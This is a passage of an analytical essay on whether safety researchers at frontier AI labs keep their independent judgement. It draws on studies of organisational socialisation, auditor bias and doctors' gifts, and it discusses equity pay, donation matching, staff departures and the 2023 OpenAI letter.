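The model also assumes that people judge a job by what would happen if someone else took it. The 2004 version concedes that, on this assumption, a pacifist might join the army because he would shoot fewer people than the next recruit. A pacifist who objects to taking part at all would stay home. People disagree about joining AI labs in much the same way, so the labs probably get more people who consider who would take the job instead. Such people may also find it easier to stay in a job they dislike, since someone worse could always replace them.

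### Four protections, and when they fail

Even a well-chosen reviewer has to keep her judgement for years. Four things might help her to do so.

When a researcher has published her views before joining a lab, readers can notice if she later abandons them. They are most likely to notice a clear reversal on a question they still care about. If the researcher stops writing about the question, they have nothing new to compare with her old views. Carlsmith considers himself lucky to have set out many of his core views on AI in public before he joined a lab. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI in general, as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, but that he would get the company's approval for writing about his own work there. His public record will therefore be thinnest on that work, which is the subject he knows best. A visible change of view also doesn't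 prove capture. Carlsmith declined to promise that he would learn nothing that brought him closer to his new colleagues' views. That seems reasonable, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether a change came from learning or from capture.

Friends and readers outside the company can notice things that colleagues have stopped noticing. Carlsmith planned to keep in touch with people who hold a range of views. In the comments under his announcement, one reader asked why somebody who might have to judge a model unsafe should take shares in the company. Carlsmith said the question made him think harder, and he replied at length, but he still decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later.

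In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said that his social environment, his stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know put more pressure on his thinking than his shares did. If he is right, outside friends matter more than most financial precautions. Those friends are little help once they also join the lab or come to depend on money from its staff, and they can't comment on what he isn't allowed to tell them.

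A researcher who could easily get another job has less reason to keep quiet in this one. Peirce (1981), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market*, discusses an ambitious official who gets ahead by writing reports he doesn't believe, and suggests the man might resign if he had less to lose by leaving. Good AI researchers are in demand, so this protection should be strong at the moment. But the best offers often come from other labs, and a researcher who wants one may be careful about criticising the industry as a whole. Rival offers also raise pay. In Besley and Ghatak's model, once the outside offer is good enough, it determines the bonus. A lab that has to match its competitors ends up paying far more than a non-profit could, so moving to a non-profit means a bigger pay cut. The protection would fail altogether in a slump when every lab was cutting safety jobs.

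Finally, a researcher who can do without a lab's money is harder to capture. Carlsmith said he would try to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value. Plans like this tend to weaken as people acquire mortgages and children. Giving the money away doesn't fully solve the problem, because a researcher who means to donate her shares still wants them to be worth a lot, and she can tell herself her reason is unselfish.

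### Does joining still signal sacrifice?

A choice is good evidence of conviction if people without the conviction would not make it. Working on AI risk at a small non-profit in 2014 meant low pay and some ridicule, so few people did it for the career. Today, plenty of people with no particular fear of AI would like a safety job at a frontier lab. One commenter under Carlsmith's announcement put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, far more than most non-profits could pay. Taking such a job is therefore little evidence that someone is willing to give things up.

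High pay isn't evidence of a lack of conviction, though. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a devoted employee with excellent offers elsewhere will also be well paid. Nor do good career prospects always attract the wrong people. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf et al. (2020) studied whether the prospect of a career in public service attracts talent at the expense of concern for others. The talented recruits in their study did better work, and child malnutrition fell by 25%. This is encouraging about competence, but a health worker's employer wants malnutrition to fall, so the result doesn't show how such recruits would behave if the employer wanted something else. In Prendergast's more pessimistic model, higher pay can attract enough people motivated by money to lower average effort.

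Better evidence would be a sacrifice the person has made, such as spending years at a non-profit when a lab would have hired her, or turning down a promotion to work on something less popular. A MATS fellowship is now good for a career too, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than a blog from 2012.

### One in thirty

The defenders' argument doesn't require every member of a safety team to resist capture, because a single person can tell a regulator or a journalist about serious wrongdoing. *Ten people on the inside* similarly claims that ten thoughtful staff doing ordinary safety work could substantially reduce the risk from a company that gave them very little to work with.

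Suppose a safety team has 30 members who all know about some serious wrongdoing, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If these assumptions were realistic, it would hardly matter that most safety staff were captured.

The 96% figure holds only if members decide independently. Suppose instead that half the time the whole team shares a belief that makes the wrongdoing look acceptable, for example that a careful lab has to cut this corner to stay ahead of a careless one. Each member then has a 1% chance of reporting, compared with 19% when the team doesn't share the belief. Each member's overall chance of reporting is still 10%, but the chance that at least one reports falls from 96% to about 63%, because the shared belief tends to keep everyone silent at once.

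Close friendships can lower the chance even further. If the 30 people form three groups of ten and each group decides together, the team is effectively three people and the chance is 27%. If all 30 decide together, it is 10%.

Shared pressure lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once. A strict confidentiality agreement or a frightening manager might cut each person's chance from 10% to 2%. Even if all 30 still decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be only about 45%. Limiting who knows also makes a report less likely. If the company tells just five of the 30 what is going on, and each has the original 10% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 41%.

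Researchers may also leave it to each other to speak up. In Prendergast's model, people have less incentive to take a post and work hard in it when others seem likely to do the same. A researcher who thinks that one of her 29 colleagues will surely speak up has less reason to risk her own career, and knowing the 96% figure might lead her to keep quiet.

Staff who decide together are more likely to act in large numbers, which a threat of mass resignation requires. If 30 people each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that ten or more report it is under one in a thousand. If they all decide together, the chance that all 30 report it is 10%. But a regulator who needs a tip-off is better served by staff who think separately. A team of old friends with the same worries might therefore be quite good at a joint walkout but rather bad at producing someone who sees that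 the whole team has gone wrong.

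## How can work inside a company change what a researcher believes?

Thirty people who joined a safety team because they feared AI could all come to believe that a careful lab has to cut corners to stay ahead. They might have learned facts at work that support this belief, they might have picked it up from each other, or everyone who rejected it might have left. The team would look the same from outside in each case, but its agreement is good evidence for the belief only if the members learned such facts.

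### How a newcomer's views move

*Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (Schein, 1968) examines how new members adapt to an organisation's values, and warns that too much conformity has dangers, as does too little. Charles O'Reilly, who studied company culture as a form of social control, thought that firms with strong cultures build commitment in similar ways to cults and religious organisations. Members commit themselves a little at a time, managers help them interpret their reasons for working, colleagues give consistent cues about what matters, and approval serves as a reward, all without anyone needing to lie or make threats.

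Suppose a researcher joins a lab believing that it releases models far too quickly. She has lunch every day with people who find the schedule normal. Nobody argues with her, but she notices which worries people answer seriously and which they only nod at politely, and she starts to raise the ones they answer.

She also comes to trust her colleagues, many of whom worry about AI themselves. When one of them says a test is good enough, she usually believes it, because she can't check everything. She can also see test results and plans that outsiders can't, and some outside criticism turns out to be factually wrong. This tempts her to discount outside criticism in general, including objections to the company's whole strategy that don't depend on any internal document.

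A researcher's questions change too. She used to ask whether anyone should build the kind of models her company makes. Now her manager wants to know whether the new model is safer than the last one, or than a competitor's next release. The company has good reason to ask that, but someone who spends all day on it may stop thinking about whether such models should be built at all.

A researcher who wants four weeks of testing before a release may agree to three. By the next release, three weeks is normal and the argument is about two. She might have refused two weeks at the start, but refusing now would mean admitting that three was too few. People tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done, so she may come to think that two weeks is plenty.

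Eventually her manager needs a deputy and picks someone whose judgement he trusts, who probably tends to agree with him. The next newcomers then learn from the deputy which views are considered sensible.

A friendly company may change people more than a strict one. In a survey of students before their job search and again up to 18 months after graduation, changes in their values were linked to having a clear sequence of career steps and experienced colleagues who guided them and accepted them as they were. Formal group training had no such link with how well they fit the company. If AI labs are similar, a lab that tells worried researchers their worry is an asset could change them more than a lab that tries to talk them out of it.

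### A team can change when nobody in it does

Ben Schneider, an American organisational psychologist, thought his colleagues paid too much attention to how organisations shape people and too little to which people are in them. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise his attraction-selection-attrition model as a cycle in which people are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations select similar people, and those who don't fit leave. Schneider thought the cycle began with the founder's goals, and he feared it would eventually make an organisation too uniform to cope when its surroundings changed.

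Attrition matters most for whether concern about AI lasts in a safety team. Suppose 100 safety staff are evenly split over whether their lab takes enough care, and each year 5% of the satisfied staff and 25% of the dissatisfied staff leave. If the lab hires nobody new, about 43 satisfied and 21 dissatisfied people remain after three years, and the satisfied share has risen from 50% to 67%. Selective exit, in which the people who disagree most are the most likely to leave, can therefore make a team much less critical even if no member changes their mind.

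The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues) tested about 13,000 managers from 142 US organisations and found statistically significant differences in personality between organisations, but in a sample that large even a small difference would be significant. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) found that personality varied less among employees with longer service. This could be because misfits leave, or because the job gradually changes people.

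The evidence that fit matters is stronger for hiring than for job choice. In *The Role of Person-Organization Fit in Organizational Selection Decisions* (1995), interviewers' sense of how well a candidate fitted the organisation had the largest effect on whom they recommended, even after allowing for qualifications. *Do People Make the Place?* reports that, among people with job offers from the same two organisations, those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured.

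Believing that one's employer may cause a catastrophe seems a much stronger reason to leave than personality, so selective exit could be worse at AI labs than in these studies. But some worried staff stay because they think someone less worried would replace them, which would reduce selective exit.

### What happened to 171 new auditors

To separate people who change from people who leave, researchers have to follow the same individuals from the start. *Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest US accounting firms for about two and a half years. Senior people at each firm sorted a set of statements about values, such as innovation or attention to detail, by how well each described the firm. The recruits sorted the same statements by how much they cared about each value. Chatman measured a recruit's fit by how closely the two orderings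 matched.

Some of the fit between recruits' values and the firm's existed before they started work. Recruits who had spent more time with the firm's people beforehand fit better on arrival, and those who fit well adjusted faster. Fit on arrival correlated with job satisfaction a year later (0.39) and with staying at the firm (about 0.35). Fit therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in who stayed (0.35²), so many recruits left despite a good fit or stayed despite a poor one.

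The firms also changed people after hiring them. Recruits who socialised more with colleagues moved closer to the firm's values during their first year, and those who went through the most vigorous socialisation ended up fitting the firm better than the rest. Chatman describes the results as "some support" for her hypotheses, which seems about right. People who already like a firm probably go to more of its parties, so liking the firm may explain some of the apparent effect of socialising. Accounting firms also train people for a profession, so a recruit could be learning to think like an accountant rather than like an employee of one firm.

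The study is good evidence that selection and socialization can both happen in the same workplace, but much weaker evidence about how fast a committed researcher at an AI lab would change. Chatman's auditors were starting their careers, and nothing suggests that they had long-held views about the dangers of auditing. A preference for teamwork may also be easier to change than a belief about human extinction, which a person has reasons for and may have defended in public.

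### How honest auditors drift

Auditors doing their actual job are a closer comparison, because they judge a company that would like a favourable answer. In the US, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) wrote *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* after a series of accounting scandals, including the collapse of Enron. They thought deliberate corruption was the exception, and argued that most auditors don't notice the pressures that slowly build up on them, a process they call moral seduction. This differed from the usual economic view that an auditor decides whether to be honest or to collude.

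They describe how an auditor might come to take part in a cover-up over four years. In the first year, he lets a client keep an accounting practice that is just within the rules. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it, partly because objecting would cast doubt on his decision the year before. By the third year, he is approving a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it before the next audit. In the fourth, he and the client are covering up what they have done.

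This is a hypothesis about how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, could have signed off on its accounts, not a record of what any auditor did. It is plausible because an auditor who objects will immediately disappoint people he works with every day and may lose income, while the penalty for going along may never come. A safety researcher who approves a slightly weaker test is in a similar position, except that an accident could do far more harm than a corporate bankruptcy.

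Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of this account in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company under inspection had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

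The auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just shut down, and the consent form they signed mentioned bias in its title. A line about an imaginary employer still affected them, which is worrying, but the effect was modest, and both groups rejected most of the accounts.

In a second experiment, ordinary volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards they gave an estimate of its value that only the experimenter saw, and earned extra money if it came close to the view of impartial experts. The sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They apparently believed these figures, since they had nothing to gain by exaggerating in private. How the experimenters paid them made no significant difference.

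The volunteers knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These amounts add up to about $1 million, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. In the comments under Carlsmith's announcement, an Anthropic employee said that he could hardly remember thinking about his shares when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and these results support that. The employee accepted that readers had no particular reason to take his word for it.

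Having a side was enough to bias advisers, even without a friendship with the client. In a third experiment, some advisers spent a few minutes getting to know their client and others never met theirs, and the difference in bias between the two groups was too small to be reliable.

Even an unselfish motive can bias a researcher's judgement. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* reports a test in which eighty experienced auditors were reluctant to warn investors about a struggling client because they feared the warning would bankrupt it. A safety researcher might similarly hold back a warning because she thinks it would help a more reckless lab take the lead. She may find this motive harder to recognise as a source of bias than a wish to protect her salary.

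The participants in these experiments had no earlier opinion about the companies they judged, which is the main weakness of the experiments as a test of lab safety teams. The experiments can't show whether a role would weaken a belief someone has held for a decade. They are more relevant to new judgements, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release.

Moore and colleagues suggest that a lab could have safety staff justify their conclusions to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. People reason more carefully under those conditions. Reporting to an executive with a launch date doesn't meet them, because staff know what the executive would like to hear.

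### Can people stay loyal to both?

Some people do remain committed both to an organisation and to a cause at odds with it, such as a feminist in a traditional company. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully (1995) called them "tempered radicals". They keep up ties with others who share the cause, learn to put their case in language the organisation understands, and look for small wins. They are good evidence that conviction can survive a job, but we can't learn from them how often it does, because people who gave up the cause no longer count as tempered radicals. Insiders can also find it hard to tell a small win from a small concession. For example, a researcher who got three weeks of testing when her manager wanted two might describe it as either.

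Carlsmith similarly planned to keep in touch with people of varied views. He calls people "epistemically permeable", meaning that they easily absorb beliefs from those around them, and he expected Anthropic to be a very particular environment, perhaps an echo chamber. 80,000 Hours also warns that those around you may change your mind without your ever meeting an argument you would now accept.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that such precautions work. She thinks researchers who join a lab to make it safer will usually absorb its values before they can influence anything. Her generous estimate is that one in ten would stay true to their purpose. She had earlier considered whether people who care about wild animals should take jobs in US government agencies so that they could influence policy when an opportunity arose. After some interviews and a look at historical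 cases, she decided it was a bad idea.

Her figure of one in ten is a guess, and other members of the AI risk community gave reasons to doubt it. One pointed to effective altruists who took jobs in finance to donate their pay, and thought that far more than a tenth had kept their values. He admitted that he had no data, and that an AI company's plans may conflict with those values, while a bank's business is merely unrelated to them. Another reply was that lab staff and their friends influence each other, so researchers could ask friends to watch them for signs of capture and step in if necessary.

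Those friends compete with her colleagues for influence, though, and a lone newcomer's views can shift a long way without her noticing. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%, her colleagues put it at 10%, and each month she closes 2% of the remaining gap. Her estimate falls by only 0.6 percentage points in the first month, but after five years it is about 19%. She is unlikely to change her colleagues' views much, because in a team of 50 her arrival raises the average estimate by only 0.6 points.

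In this simple model, outside friends only partly offset her colleagues' influence. If she also moves 1% of the way each month toward friends who put the risk at 40%, her estimate settles at 20% rather than 10%. To stay near 40%, she would have to give her friends far more weight than her colleagues. Elmore's pessimism is more convincing for a lone idealist than for someone joining a team with many worried members, because that team's average estimate may be close to the newcomer's own.

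### Learning or capture?

The calculation would be the same if the colleagues were right. A researcher whose estimate falls from 40% to 19% has learned something if she saw safety methods work better than she expected, but she has been captured if it fell only because her colleagues seemed calm. Both may well have contributed, and she may not know how much each did.

Holden Karnofsky's views on pausing AI development show how hard it is to judge from outside whether a job has changed someone's beliefs. In an interview, speaking for himself, he said that if he ran an AI company, no level of capability would by itself make him halt development, but clear signs that a very powerful AI was malign would. In uncertain cases, he would want to know what a pause could achieve, such as whether other companies would follow. A critic could say that this condition is convenient for a lab employee. But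 before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he also thought that the company need not shut down unilaterally, partly because some competitors would carry on. So people can reach views like this without a lab's influence.

People outside the labs face social pressure too. A campaigner whose friends and funders all expect disaster would put those relationships at risk by becoming more optimistic. A commenter on Carlsmith's post agreed that pessimists should watch for this, but thought it fair to hold employees to a higher standard when their product might destroy the world. Elmore told one of her critics that the labs had already influenced him through the technical research community. She may have been right, but her claim is hard to test if disagreement itself counts as a sign of capture.

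Better evidence would start with views that people recorded before they joined. Carlsmith, for example, wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone, and that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. If he later rejects either claim, readers can ask what new evidence persuaded him. One participant in the argument over Elmore's post suggested that researchers also publicly name, in advance, the events that would make them consider leaving and those that would make them leave. If a researcher keeps finding reasons why such an event doesn't count, something besides what they have learned is probably affecting their views.

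The direction of change is also informative. A researcher who expects a year in a lab to give her good evidence for worrying less should already worry less, so she shouldn't be able to predict which way genuine learning will move her views. If anything, recruits should become slightly disillusioned, because the people most likely to join a lab are those who think most highly of it, and some of them will have overestimated it. If 45 of 50 recruits came to think better of their employer, either outsiders had been badly unfair to the company or something other than evidence had influenced the recruits.

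How far a change of mind spreads also matters. Suppose a researcher discovers that her lab's tests for biological weapons are better than she had thought, which is a good reason to trust those tests. If she also becomes more relaxed about the company's lobbying and more convinced that its rivals are reckless over the same months, her discovery about the tests can't explain those changes.

Surveys that compare estimates of AI risk by employer are weak evidence that working at a company changes what researchers believe. If staff at a lab put the risk at 15% and staff at non-profits put it at 35%, the whole gap could come from who joined and who left. Researchers can also come to trust their employer while still fearing AI, so a survey would need to measure trust and fear separately.

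A convincing study would question the same people before and after they joined a lab, and compare them with similar applicants whom the lab almost hired. Suppose both groups initially put the risk from AI at 30%, and three years later the employees put it at 18% and the applicants at 25%. Public events would then explain about 5 points of the employees' 12-point drop, and something about the job would explain the other 7. Those 7 points could still reflect private information that employees saw at work. The lab could test this by showing the same information to a few outsiders. If the outsiders' estimates fell by 4 points, the remaining 3 would look like capture.

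The researchers would also have to keep questioning people after they left. Someone who resigns keeps what she learned at the lab but no longer spends her days with her colleagues there. If her worries came back within a year without new evidence, that would suggest her surroundings had been suppressing them. But this result would be hard to interpret, because people often leave after a quarrel, and their new friends will influence them too.

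## Do pay and shares weaken independence?

Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares or share options, whose value depends on the company's commercial success. A safety researcher's savings may therefore depend on a launch she ought to oppose.

The lab usually promises a new employee shares, or options to buy shares later at a price fixed now. These vest, or become hers, in instalments over several years, and if she leaves early she loses any that haven't vested. While the company is private, she can generally sell vested shares only when it arranges a sale to investors, known as a tender offer. After the company lists on a stock exchange, she can sell them on the open market, but typically only once a lock-up of some months has ended. Options make her even more sensitive to the share price, because their value changes by a larger percentage than the price does. If she can pay $40 for a share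 that trades at $80, a 10% fall in the share price cuts the value of her option by 20%.

Suppose a safety researcher owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Delaying a launch would cut the share price by 5%, costing her $250,000. Launching on time carries a 1% chance of an accident that ruins the company, which costs her $50,000 on average. If she considered only her own money, she would approve the launch. But suppose the accident would also do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. Counting the losses to shareholders and everyone else, launching on time has an expected cost of $215 billion, compared with $75 billion for the delay. Her shares give her a reason to fear accidents, but the most she can lose on them is $5 million, however much an accident harms other people.

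### What the shares are worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83, raised a record $81.3 billion and reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 two trading days later. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A researcher who finds a serious fault in Claude in January will have to decide what to do about it while most of her wealth is in shares she can't sell. Even after that restriction ends, insider-trading law generally bars staff from selling on important non-public information.

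OpenAI is still private. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of that year. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

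Some staff have already turned their shares into cash. In August 2026, OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Two months earlier, Wilson (2026) estimated in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. These sales can make a researcher less dependent on her job. Google DeepMind's staff instead receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose value depends on much besides AI models.

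### Should people who assess risk hold shares?

Adam Scholl raised this question with Carlsmith in November 2025, commenting on Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic. Scholl thought anyone taking a job like evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum if they found further training or deployment unsafe. Ideally, he said, people with influence over risk assessment would also sell their shares in other AI companies. He worried less about those shares, because a lab's staff can affect their own employer's value much more than another company's.

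Another reader wondered whether someone whose judgement could be swayed by shares was the right person for the job at all. The reply was that nobody can yet measure AI risk well, so it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision puts humanity's survival at stake, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. This seems right, since the auditors who leaned toward an imaginary client in Moore and colleagues' experiment were also judging cases with no clear answer.

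Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said shares might bias his beliefs about a model. They might also give him a reason to choose what was worse for the world even if he saw the facts clearly, for example if Anthropic had to decide whether to drop out of the race. Refusing the shares would help with both problems, though he noted that people can also keep quiet to protect a salary.

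Still, the sum was large enough that he did not want to turn it down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also mentioned his freedom to change careers, his family and the possibility of having children. He was candid about giving weight to selfish reasons as well as unselfish ones. He accepted the shares for now but could sell them or give them up later, particularly if his role or influence changed. However, this postpones the decision to a time when he will have spent longer at the company and have more to lose.

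He was also unsure what rule a lab should adopt. It could pay everybody in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while matching their colleagues' total pay. If it did neither, safety staff could refuse their shares and earn far less. But then researchers who care about both safety and money would have another reason to work on making models more powerful instead.

Cash of equal value looks like the best of these options, and it would be cheap. Olson's headcounts imply that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170 safety staff. Even if Anthropic employed all of them and paid each $550,000 a year, a commenter's figure for its mid-level offers, the total would be about $94 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of what the company raised in November. Senior researchers would cost more, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

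Anthropic already accepts the principle for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose most of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's intended members as "financially disinterested trustees". But the staff who test the models can hold shares, even though the board presumably relies on their findings.

Selling shares doesn't always remove the conflict. Scholl had raised a similar point in April 2024, when Holden Karnofsky announced a move from Open Philanthropy to a foreign policy think tank. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky, through his marriage to Anthropic's president, might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that the shares were his wife's to sell and that they carried important voting rights.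 He said he couldn't claim to be impartial about her company with or without them, and called this a conflict of interest that "isn't going away". He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and eight months later he was working for Anthropic.

### Are colleagues a bigger problem than shares?

The Anthropic employee who felt more pressure on his thinking from his social environment than from his shares guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect on a person's views about AI as owning shares did. He added that if the value of his shares steered his behaviour, he would put much more effort into reducing his tax bill.

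Moore and colleagues' experiment with advisers to buyers and sellers gives Carlsmith some support, because the advisers' role biased them but the way they were paid made no significant difference. But the payments in an experiment are tiny compared with the value of a lab's shares. The pay comparison also covers only beliefs, so it doesn't address his other worry, that someone who sees the facts clearly might still act to protect her money.

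One commenter accepted that friends and colleagues might bias a researcher more than shares do, but thought she should still refuse the shares and also have a plan for dealing with the influence of the people around her. Refusing shares takes a single decision, whereas nobody has an equally simple way to stop being influenced by friends.

Shares might even make a researcher more persuasive inside the company, because she can tell colleagues that a delay will cost her as much as it costs them. The participant who suggested this thought the argument worked badly in public, where listeners struggle to tell what is in a company's interest and many assume that warnings of extinction are good for business.

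People's behavior under pressure is better evidence than their introspection. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Hubinger and Marks publicly backed Coxon's warnings while Anthropic was preparing to go public. If they held shares, as staff usually do, they were willing to risk some of their own money, though it is hard to say how much. Two months later the company priced its shares above the advertised range of $70 to $78, but its valuation fell well short of the $2 trillion that had seemed possible in September. A warning about the whole industry also gives customers no particular reason to leave Anthropic for a competitor.

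### When the shares are for charity

Many people in the AI risk community plan to give away much of their money, and Anthropic's donation scheme strengthens their unselfish reason to want the company to succeed.

An Anthropic employee, commenting under Carlsmith's announcement, described how the company matches donated shares. It adds three shares for each one that relatively early staff donate, on up to 50% of their equity, and one for each that later staff donate, on up to 25%. Canelakes takes the same ratios from plan documents that Anthropic filed for its listing, but the 50% and 25% limits rest on the employee's account.

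Suppose an early employee has $4 million of shares and pledges half to charity. She keeps $2 million, and charities get $8 million, made up of her other $2 million and a $6 million match from the company. If the share price then falls by 25%, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $1 million and the charities nothing. So the pledge halves her selfish interest in the share price, but the money she wants charities to have now depends on the price too, and it is four times what she kept. A later employee with the same holding could pledge $1 million and have it matched with another $1 million. She would keep $3 million and charities would get $2 million, so her selfish interest would still be larger.

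About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its program to match donated shares. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion of shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion at a share price of $95. That averages 2.3 matching shares for each one donated, so on this estimate roughly two thirds of the pledged value comes from people on the more generous matching terms. These are the longest-serving staff, who probably also have the most influence over the company.

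Another employee took the argument further. He thought that giving away his own shares barely added to his bias, because his colleagues would donate far larger sums to much the same causes. Even without those shares, he reckoned, he had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially, and so did most people reading his comment. If he is right, Scholl's remedy would do little for people like him, because a researcher who refused every share could still hope that the price went up for the sake of the charities she cares about.

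The sums are big enough to make this plausible. The planned donations, including a fund that Anthropic has set up with 5% of its shares, were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. A few days later they were worth $144 billion at $87.64, a fall of $12 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half, and the first addition would be worth about $42 billion.

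Giving up the personal profit doesn't remove this motive. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they wouldn't gain from it. But a non-profit that holds Anthropic shares has more to spend if the price rises. Anthropic's seven founders have made a weaker commitment, pledging 80% of their shares in what the company describes in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

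A researcher who believed that a launch would noticeably raise the risk of extinction should not be swayed by how much she could donate, since extinction would also kill the people she wanted to help. The wish to donate is more dangerous in smaller decisions, such as whether a model needs another two weeks of testing. She can then weigh a vague risk against the malaria nets or safety grants her money would fund, and feel responsible rather than greedy. A chemist at a tobacco company would find it much harder to justify himself this way, so strong moral commitment may make capture easier in this case.

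### What doctors noticed about themselves

As far as anyone can tell, the Anthropic employee who said he could hardly remember thinking about his shares was being honest. Doctors have said similar things about gifts from drug companies, and researchers have studied doctors more closely.

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed 117 trainee doctors in internal medicine at one American university hospital programme, and 105 replied. Of these, 61% said that drug company promotions and contacts had no influence on what they prescribed, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. Any one trainee might be unusually resistant to influence, but 61% of them can't all be, unless the programme attracted unusually resistant people. The survey did not compare their answers with their prescriptions, so it can't show which trainees were wrong about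 themselves.

Disapproval didn't stop the trainees from accepting gifts either. Thirteen thought it was inappropriate to take free lunches from drug companies at conferences, and 18 thought the same about free pens, but all of them had taken what they objected to. A pen is a trivial gift, but this suggests that people's principles may not predict what they accept.

Sah and Loewenstein (2010) ran a randomised trial with 301 American trainees in paediatrics and family medicine. Of the trainees who were simply asked about gifts from industry, 22% found them acceptable. A second group first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their medical education, and 48% of them found gifts acceptable. The remaining trainees answered those questions and also saw a suggestion that stagnant salaries and rising debts might justify taking gifts. Of these, 60% found gifts acceptable, although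 many disagreed with the suggestion.

The result casts some doubt on the idea that past sacrifice shows who can resist capture. A researcher who spent six years at a small non-profit may feel that she has earned her shares, and so be slower to ask whether she should keep them once she has a say in releases.

The medical findings apply only partly to AI researchers. Sah and Loewenstein measured what trainees said they would accept, not whether a gift changed how they treated patients. Shares are also an agreed part of a researcher's pay, so she doesn't need to justify accepting them. And gifts from drug companies come with visits and friendly conversation, which may matter more than the gifts' price. If so, the medical findings partly support the employee's view that social ties are the larger problem.

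Steinman's finding applies more directly, because it concerns how well people can judge their own independence. Instead of asking safety staff whether their shares influence them, a lab could compare the release recommendations of those who have a lot of unsold shares with those of staff who have few, among people hired at about the same time. If the first group were consistently more willing to recommend releasing similar models, the fact that they hadn't noticed any influence would be very weak evidence that there was none.

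### The letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff were expecting to sell shares soon in a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Three days later, employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless it resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

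The signers included people in charge of safety. Lilian Weng, who led the safety systems team, was among the first names on the letter. So was Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led the Superalignment team and, as a board member, had voted to dismiss Altman. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the decision and had never meant to harm OpenAI. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, also called on the board to resign. Over 90% of the company signed, so most of the safety staff probably did too, but the few dozen people who didn't sign could have included much of a small team.

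The letter did not mention money. It said the board had jeopardised the staff's work and undermined the company's mission, and had never provided written evidence for its allegations. It also said the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

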